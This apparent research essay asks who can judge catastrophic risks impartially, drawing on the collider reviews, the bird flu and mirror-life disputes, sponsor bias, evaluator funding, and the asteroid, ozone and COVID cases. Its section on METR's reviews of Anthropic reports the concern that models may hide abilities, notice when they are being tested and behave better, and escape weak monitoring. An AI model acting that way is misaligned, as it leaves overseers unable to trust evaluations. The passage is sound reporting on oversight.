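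Companies currently have the most valuable monopoly on knowledge, because only their staff can study an advanced model from training to everyday use. This monopoly could be weakened without much danger to the public, unlike the one on military secrets. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving approved academics samples of usage data with personal details protected, giving accredited auditors more, and letting regulators demand whatever they need. Companies would get some legal protection in return, much as banks do when they report suspicious payments. This would help with models already in public use, but an unreleased model has no public usage to sample.

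## Who can judge a risk impartially

The people who understand a risky activity best are often the ones who want it to go ahead. AI companies know the most about their own models, and virologists about the viruses they modify. Outsiders have less to gain from a reassuring answer, but they may be unable to check it. Particle physics is a good test case because nobody stood to make much money and the experts were very probably right that their experiments were safe, yet their safety reviews still contained serious mistakes.

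### The collider reviews

In 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people worried that the machine might destroy the Earth. Collisions between gold nuclei might conceivably produce a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into the same matter until it had consumed the planet. Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger, and a second group at CERN, the European laboratory, wrote its own assessment.

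Both groups had theoretical reasons to think such a disaster impossible. They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions and have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. The physicists used the survival of the Moon and stars to calculate an upper bound on the risk. The CERN group's main bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, over the collider's planned ten years.

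Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that nobody had asked how small the risk needed to be. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the bound by the world's population at the time:

6 billion × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 120 expected deaths

The Brookhaven group's most cautious upper bound on the probability of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000. Multiplied by a world population of about six billion, that bound allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called multiplying the probability by the population "absurd".

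An upper bound is not an estimate, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but he criticised the claim that the bounds were reassuring enough by themselves. Some of the physicists' statements were wrong. The CERN group wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as the group's own bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The Brookhaven group said that a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

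After Kent complained, the Brookhaven group withdrew that description and relied on its theoretical arguments instead. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the collider partly because of the original version. As far as he knew, the laboratory had not sought approval again. In April 2003, its website still linked to the uncorrected report.

Kent derived an acceptable limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing a risk until it is below 1 in a million a year, even if an accident would probably kill only about five people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and giving full weight to future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²². Kent partly agreed with the objection that these limits ignore the benefits of research, but said that benefits could justify accepting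 a risk, not calling it negligible, and that the physicists hadn't made that argument. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it.

### When the argument may be wrong

A very small estimate has another weakness, which is that the argument behind it may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

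P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the first number even smaller would achieve almost nothing.

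A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The CERN group's calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

The safety case for RHIC contained a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, the cosmologist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. Their corrected bound on the risk, less than 1 in a trillion a year, was even more reassuring than the original, but the physicists who approved the experiment could not have known that.

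A second argument helps if it would still hold when the first one fails. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. CERN's later review of the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments to show that the collider would not create a dangerous black hole. But physicists trained in the same theories may make the same mistake in every argument.

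One could object that the formula forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no more reason to fear dropping the pencil than holding on to it, so the two remote dangers cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are far from tiny.

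A court seems like an impartial place to settle such questions. In 2008 two critics asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American work on the Large Hadron Collider. The judge dismissed the case without considering the danger, because the US government's part in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists have not published a probability for a black-hole disaster, although one mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A judge could not check that number, but could ask who chose the reviewers and what they would lose if they reported a danger.

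### The bird flu dispute

The danger the physicists were assessing was probably imaginary, but everyone in the dispute over bird flu in 2011 and 2012 agreed that the danger was real. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another. Two university teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions that could spread between mammals. They argued that the results would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Critics thought the benefit was small and that an accident, or someone copying the work, could start a pandemic.

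The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. When the researchers tried to publish, the government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The NIH administered the board, and most of its members came from universities. In December 2011 the board advised the researchers and journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. That month the NIH's director and two senior colleagues defended the research in a newspaper article headlined "A flu virus risk worth taking".

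Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full. Most of the 22 were flu researchers, and Fouchier and Kawaoka were among them. The NIH then asked the American board to review the revised papers. The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the NIH had arranged a one-sided meeting to get that result. The majority may simply have found the new information persuasive, but outsiders could not easily tell, because the NIH had both paid for the research and organised its review.

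The disagreement also came late, because the board saw the papers only after the teams had made the viruses. The board could only advise on who should read about the viruses. The Dutch government had more power, and made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his paper to the journal.

The United States has changed its rules several times since. It stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with a special review committee. The committee considered only a handful of projects and did not publish its members' names. A broader policy issued in 2024 would have relied on scientists to identify their own risky work before their universities and funders reviewed it.

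President Trump replaced that approach in May 2025, the day before it would have taken effect, with an executive order that remains the basis of US policy in 2026. The order paused federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The White House science office missed its 120-day deadline for writing a new policy. In the meantime, the NIH asked scientists to suspend more than 40 projects, including tuberculosis studies that many specialists thought safe. A funder can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient, depending on who is pressuring it.

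### The warning about mirror life

Scientists sometimes argue against their own research, even when they have something to gain from it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and natural predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

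Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Some of them had been trying to make one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to make them.

A warning is more persuasive when it goes against the interests of the person giving it. In an invented example, 10% of proposed experiments are dangerous. A reviewer with no stake in the experiments correctly judges 90% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones. A reviewer who hopes to run them recognises 20% of the dangerous ones but wrongly calls only 1% of the safe ones dangerous.

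| Verdict | Chance of danger if the reviewer is disinterested | Chance of danger if the reviewer hopes to run the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| "Dangerous" | 50% | 69% |

The hopeful reviewer's reassurance barely lowers the original 10%, but a warning from the same person deserves more attention than one from an outsider.

It was also easier to be candid at this stage than it had been with bird flu, because no one yet had a mirror cell, a product or an industry to protect, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished papers and reputations to defend. The group would still allow research on mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs and can't reproduce.

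In 2025 scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that mirror bacteria were a distant prospect and that restrictions should not hold back his field. He has an interest in that conclusion, but he also knows better than most how hard the next steps are. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* observed that countries still had no plan for dealing with the risk. Nobody is known to have defied the warning, but no laboratory close to succeeding has yet had to decide whether to heed it.

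### What sponsors pay for

Evidence on how money affects research is much better in medicine than in work on catastrophic risk. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that it was not. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) agreed.

Tobacco is an extreme case. A 2017 review by Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Obviously worse methods did not explain the difference. Companies may mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising, or compare their products with weak alternatives.

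They may also leave bad results unpublished. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what journals had published. Of the published trials, 94% looked positive. The FDA, which had seen all 74, considered only 51% positive, so even a doctor who carefully read every published paper would have been misled.

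The same could easily happen with AI, since a company decides which of its internal tests to describe. There are too few outside reviews of AI companies to calculate a similar percentage, so the best evidence comes from examining the existing reviews closely.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework commits it to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. Its August 2026 report, *Risk Report* (2026), included an assessment of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims their developers did not intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, the company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The limitations Anthropic listed included the possibility that its models had stronger hidden abilities than it believed and realised more often that they were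 being tested. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which concerned Claude's own safety.

METR published an outside review of that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They saw nothing beyond the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. An earlier review, METR (2025), drew on unredacted drafts and on further evidence that Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation.

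Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

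This reassurance is weak, because it will stop holding as the models improve. The reviewers also accepted Anthropic's conclusion while doubting much of its argument, so by the formula in Ord and colleagues' paper, most of the remaining risk lies in what the argument may have missed. In a March review, METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic about how well the company's alignment tests would detect a problem, since a model that notices a test may behave better than usual.

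An outside reviewer can also bring its own evidence. Anthropic's February report concluded that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and criticised a staff survey because the sample was small and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported the conclusion.

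On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive the employee-like access that Amodei promised in September. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six of them moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

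The first results, in November, were more critical on one important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to say so and to describe in general terms what was missing, which is far better than silence, but readers still have to trust METR.

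### Who pays the outsiders

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a building that also hosted some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a company might have to refuse to audit it. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

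METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Like most nonprofits and university centres in the field, it relies on donations. Some of the largest donors also have money in AI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded and first funded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, also invested in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If a fund like that paid for safety evaluations, the evaluators' budgets would rise and fall with the value of the company they were judging.

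These interests may bias judgments in either direction. An investor may prefer reassuring findings, while a donor motivated by fear of AI may prefer alarming ones. A centre for studying catastrophic risk would find it hard to raise money if it said the risks were negligible. Ord and colleagues, who all worked at such a centre, warn that protesters can bias a risk assessment to overstate the danger, just as advocates can bias it to understate the danger.

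### Safeguards that help

The best evidence for separating reviewers' pay from the people they review comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some of the plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a government or an independent board could choose the evaluators.

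Payment is only part of the problem, as a comparison of several reviews makes clear.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | What they could see | Freedom to publish | Power to stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC, 1999 | The laboratory | Published physics | Full | None |
| US board on bird flu, 2011–2012 | The government, which also funded the research | The teams' papers | Its advice was public | None |
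| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic | One internal report | Anthropic could redact or veto | None |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | Anthropic | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact | None |
| FDA on a new drug | The law | Trial data the company must submit | Broad, except for trade secrets | Can refuse approval |

Industry fees pay for nearly half of the FDA's budget, so the agency is not financially separate from the companies it regulates. But a company can't take its drug to a friendlier American regulator, and it owes the fee even if the FDA rejects the drug. The agency's access and legal power partly make up for its lack of separate funding.

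Understanding a risk can be useless without the power to act on it. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that cold weather could cause a seal to fail. They had the expertise and the data, and they stood to gain nothing from a delay. *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes NASA's response as disdainful. The company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

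Whoever has the power to stop an activity should not also be responsible for promoting it. Congress accepted this for nuclear energy in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has not done the same for research on dangerous pathogens. Senator Rand Paul has proposed an independent board that could block federal money for such research, taking the decision away from agencies like the NIH that fund it. The board would have no authority over privately funded experiments or anything done abroad.

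## Who did what when risks were reduced

Even an impartial warning reduces a risk only if somebody acts on it. People acted on warnings about asteroids, the ozone layer and COVID-19. In each case there are good records of who found the danger, who paid, who made the rules, who built the remedy and what changed.

How much a participant mattered depends on what would have happened without it. In a hypothetical example, a survey finds 900 asteroids. It would have found only 200 without government money, so the government's contribution is 700. Without the university that ran the telescope, another university would have run it and found 850, so the first university's contribution is 50, even though its staff made every discovery. Contributions measured this way needn't add up to the total. If a project needs both a funder and a university, and neither could be replaced, they can each truthfully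 claim credit for the whole result.

### Asteroids

Academics did most of the early work on asteroid risk. The first major search for asteroids near the Earth began in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022). In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1981 the University of Arizona provided a telescope for a search called Spacewatch, and NASA paid for the first instruments, according to *History and Current Programs*, a chapter of a later NASA report. Spacewatch used electronic detectors instead of the photographic plates used in earlier searches.

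At the rate astronomers were searching, a nearly complete list of the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit would have taken several centuries. *The Spaceguard Survey*, a NASA study requested by Congress, estimated in 1992 that a network of new telescopes could do it in about 25 years. Nobody built the network, which would have cost about $50 million. In July 1994, pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left scars larger than the Earth. In 1998, Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, or some 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA mostly refurbished old, little-used telescopes and reached the goal at the end of 2010, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*.

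Government funded most of the asteroid discoveries since then, and universities made most of them. NASA-funded work has found more than 98% of the known near-Earth asteroids, according to Landis and colleagues. Two surveys, one run by the University of Arizona and the other by the University of Hawaii, made between 80% and 92% of each year's discoveries over a decade, according to the House Subcommittee on Space & Aeronautics' *From Detection to Deflection* (2025).

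NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 asteroids wider than a kilometre and estimates that 50 more remain to be found. One of that size hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years, according to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*, so the chance of an impact in any century is about 1 in 7,000. None of the known ones is heading for the Earth any time soon. If the undiscovered ones are as dangerous as the average, the remaining chance is

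(50 ÷ 924) × (1 ÷ 7,000) ≈ 1 in 130,000

The same calculation for 1998, when astronomers still had 80% of them left to find, gives about 1 in 9,000. The survey lowered the estimate without moving any asteroids, by showing that most of the danger people had feared wasn't there. If the danger had been real, they would probably have had decades to prepare.

The calculation covers only the chance of an impact. Finding asteroids does not improve how well modern economies and infrastructure would cope with one, and Baum (2022) points out in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the final death toll would depend on this unless the impact killed everyone immediately.

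Progress on smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a region, has been much slower. In 2005 Congress called near-Earth objects "a serious and credible threat to humankind" (US Code, *Near-Earth Objects*, 2018) and told NASA to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020. Four years later Congress still hadn't funded the search, according to *No Funds Existing for Deadly Asteroid Discovery* (Mark, 2009). NASA missed the deadline. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that the share found rose from 24% in 2014 to 45% in April 2025, and that one full-time civil servant oversaw NASA's planetary defence office. A space telescope called NEO Surveyor should complete most of the search. Funding problems raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028.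 NASA was still building it in October 2026 (NASA, 2026).

The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit that former astronauts helped lead, tried to do the job sooner. In 2012 it announced a $450 million asteroid-hunting space telescope called Sentinel. SpaceNews reported that it planned to raise the money the way museums and universities do for new buildings. Unlike a building, though, an asteroid survey gives donors nothing to visit, and its best result is that no asteroid hits Earth. B612 needed $30 million to $40 million a year but raised about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013. NASA had promised technical help but withdrew in 2015 because the project had missed its deadlines, according to Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*. B612 later gave up on Sentinel and turned to software that finds asteroids in old images.

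Some scientists feared that Sentinel gave NASA an excuse to put off its own telescope. Sentinel can explain only part of the delay. Researchers first proposed what became NEO Surveyor in 2006, six years before Sentinel, and NASA didn't commit to building it until 2022, seven years after it stopped working with B612. Private donors have done better as partners. Charles Simonyi and Bill Gates gave $30 million towards the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which should find a great many asteroids, and the US government paid for most of the rest. Rusty Schweickart, a co-founder of B612, chaired a panel of astronauts and other experts whose 2008 report helped lead to the international warning network.

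In September 2022, NASA tested a defence against asteroids by crashing its DART spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the spacecraft and SpaceX launched it. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid by about 33 minutes. In November 2026, the European spacecraft Hera arrived to inspect the damage and found a crater as big as a stadium, according to the *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre.

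A deflection like this needs plenty of warning. A small push along an asteroid's path changes its position later by roughly

3 × change in speed × time

so a change of one centimetre per second moves it about 9,500 kilometres in ten years, which is more than the Earth's radius, but only 950 kilometres in one year. No government has a spacecraft ready to launch, and in February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer said that the agency had located only about 40% of the 140-metre asteroids, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

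Without Congress and NASA, the search for near-Earth asteroids would probably have taken decades longer. In 2009 the United States was the only country running a survey to discover them, according to the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*. Europe had studied its own deflection test, Don Quijote, but never funded it. Better electronic cameras would have sped up discoveries anyway, so the old estimate that the search would take several centuries exaggerates what government money achieved. The universities were hard to replace in 1973, when hardly anyone else was looking, but became easier to replace once NASA was paying, because several institutions could run a telescope.

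### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Refrigerators, spray cans and foam packaging contained these gases because they are not very toxic and hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland realised that this stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. There the light splits off chlorine atoms (Cl), which destroy ozone (O₃):

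Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The US Atomic Energy Commission paid for Molina and Rowland's work on CFCs, because Rowland had asked to spend part of an existing grant on a subject that had little to do with atomic energy. He took up the subject after hearing that James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. Other researchers were close to the same discovery. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) starts its timeline with warnings by the chemist Paul Crutzen in 1970 and 1971. Two scientists at the University of Michigan were also already studying how chlorine destroys ozone. Without Molina and Rowland, somebody else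 would probably have connected CFCs to ozone loss within a few years.

The United States ended the use of CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. World production dipped, then climbed to 2.28 billion pounds in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, but it led the industry's opposition to further limits. In a 1986 statement, DuPont said it had thought there was time to wait for the research because any damage would be gradual. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, says the company suspended its search for alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president, when it no longer expected rules that would create a market for them.

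Three developments weakened the case for waiting. In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, a public research institute, reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which soon became known as the ozone hole. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American nonprofit, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency to make it regulate CFCs, and the settlement gave the agency a deadline. The UN's environment programme had also persuaded governments to negotiate. In September 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only that CFC use be halved by 1999.

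Between 1986 and 1988, DuPont went from leading the opposition to lobbying for a stronger, binding treaty (Smith 1998). But it still didn't want to stop making CFCs, and in early March 1988 its chairman said the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had fallen by up to 3% over parts of the United States and Europe since 1969, and DuPont announced that it would end production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

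The timing supports DuPont's explanation that it changed its position because of the science. But James Maxwell (1997) and a co-author argue that the company was also pursuing its economic interests, and that the threat of American regulation helped shape its position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kilogram of CFC sells for $1 and earns a profit of 5 cents, while a kilogram of a substitute sells for $3 and earns 60 cents. Nobody buys the substitute while CFCs are on sale. If a treaty bans CFCs everywhere and customers then buy half as much of the substitute, the profit of a company that sold a million kilograms of CFCs rises from $50,000 to $300,000. A ban in only one country would have helped foreign competitors, so a company whose chemists could develop substitutes had reason to prefer a treaty. CFCs also provided only about 2% of DuPont's revenue.

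Falkner (2005) argues that companies had a large influence on the rules because they controlled new technology, which accounts of the ozone treaty as a purely governmental achievement leave out. Some substitutes were cheap. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reports that food packaging makers agreed in 1988 to give up CFCs after friendly talks with environmental groups, and that an industry spokesman said customers wouldn't notice the cost.

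Getting poorer countries to take part was harder. In March 1989 they opposed a faster timetable because of the cost of substitutes and doubts about the science, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The treaty already restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which made free riding less attractive. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs in rich countries by 2000, a deadline they later moved up to 1996, and set up the Multilateral Fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since put more than $4 billion into the fund, a modest sum given that China and India were large enough producers that they could have undone other countries' cuts.

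Countries have ended about 99% of their use of the substances that the Montreal Protocol originally covered. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. In 2009 NASA scientists modelled a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that it would have lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

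The treaty still needs monitoring. In 2018 US government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported making almost none. Old foam and equipment still leaked the gas, but those emissions should have been falling. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a small nonprofit, found Chinese manufacturers that admitted using CFC-11 to make foam, and university researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Some of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

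Governments were the hardest participants to replace. No company would have stopped selling a profitable product while competitors kept selling it, and DuPont didn't promise to end production until the treaty existed. Without DuPont, other chemical companies would have developed substitutes, perhaps some years later. The British team would still have found the ozone hole without the 1974 paper, because it had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s. But scientists would have known less about the cause, and the air would have contained more CFCs.

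### COVID-19 vaccines

Work on COVID-19 vaccines began after the disease had started to spread, so this is a case of response rather than prevention. On 11 January 2020 a team led by Zhang Yongzhen of Fudan University in Shanghai released the virus's genome without waiting for official permission. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

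They could work that quickly because public money had paid for decades of research. That research included Katalin Karikó's work on mRNA. Scientists at the NIH and several universities had also learned from MERS, another coronavirus, how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Hussain Lalani and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2023) traced at least $337 million of US government spending on the science behind the mRNA vaccines before the pandemic. By March 2022 the government had spent a total of $31.9 billion, more than 90% of it on buying doses. Another team found that public bodies and charities had provided at least 97% of the identifiable funding for the technology in Oxford University's vaccine.

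The governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Its purpose was to pay for vaccines against diseases that companies had little reason to work on. CEPI is a nonprofit, but much of its money comes from governments. When Covid-19 emerged, CEPI began funding vaccines within weeks, though governments soon spent far more.

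| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | CEPI | Moderna | About $1 million | Making doses for the first trial |
| April–July 2020 | United States | Moderna | $955 million | Trials and larger-scale production |
| June 2020 | CEPI | AstraZeneca | Up to $384 million | Manufacturing Oxford's vaccine |
| July 2020 | United States | Pfizer | $1.95 billion | 100 million doses, if regulators authorised them |
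| August 2020 | United States | Moderna | $1.5 billion | 100 million doses |
| September 2020 | Germany | BioNTech | €375 million | Development and production |

Government money let companies build factories before they knew whether their vaccines worked. For example, if a production line costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a 30% chance of working and earning the company $2.5 billion, the expected return is only $750 million, so the company waits for the trial results. But if having doses six months sooner is worth $50 billion to the public, the expected public benefit is $15 billion, so a government should pay for the line even though it will probably go to waste.

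Governments also backed several vaccines at once. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, supported six. If each had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked was

1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95%

Two of the programme's vaccines had authorisation in the United States by the end of 2020, and two never received it. Outside the programme, the University of Queensland abandoned a CEPI-funded vaccine because it caused false positives on HIV tests.

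Companies manufactured the doses and ran the large trials, in which Pfizer and Moderna together enrolled more than 70,000 people. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Pfizer's revenue from the vaccine was about $37 billion in 2021. AstraZeneca promised to make no profit from its vaccine during the pandemic. Two Chinese companies, one of them state-owned, supplied nearly half of the doses delivered worldwide by October 2021.

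Estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines differ widely. A team at Imperial College London estimated 14.4 million in the first year. John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues later estimated 2.5 million from the start of vaccination to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 million to 4.0 million, according to HealthDay's *Study Estimates COVID-19 Vaccinations Prevented More Than 2.5 Million Deaths* (2025). EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* quotes Ioannidis dismissing the earlier figures as speculation. Both teams had to make assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus without vaccination and how many of them would have died, because nobody could observe either number.

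Distributing the vaccines went much worse than developing them. COVAX, which CEPI ran with the vaccine alliance Gavi and the WHO, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, mostly to poorer countries, but delivered less than half. Rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply, and India stopped exports from COVAX's main supplier in March 2021, when its own cases soared. By the end of the year, about three quarters of people in rich countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest. The Imperial team estimated that meeting the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of every country's population by the end of 2021 would have saved about 600,000 more lives.

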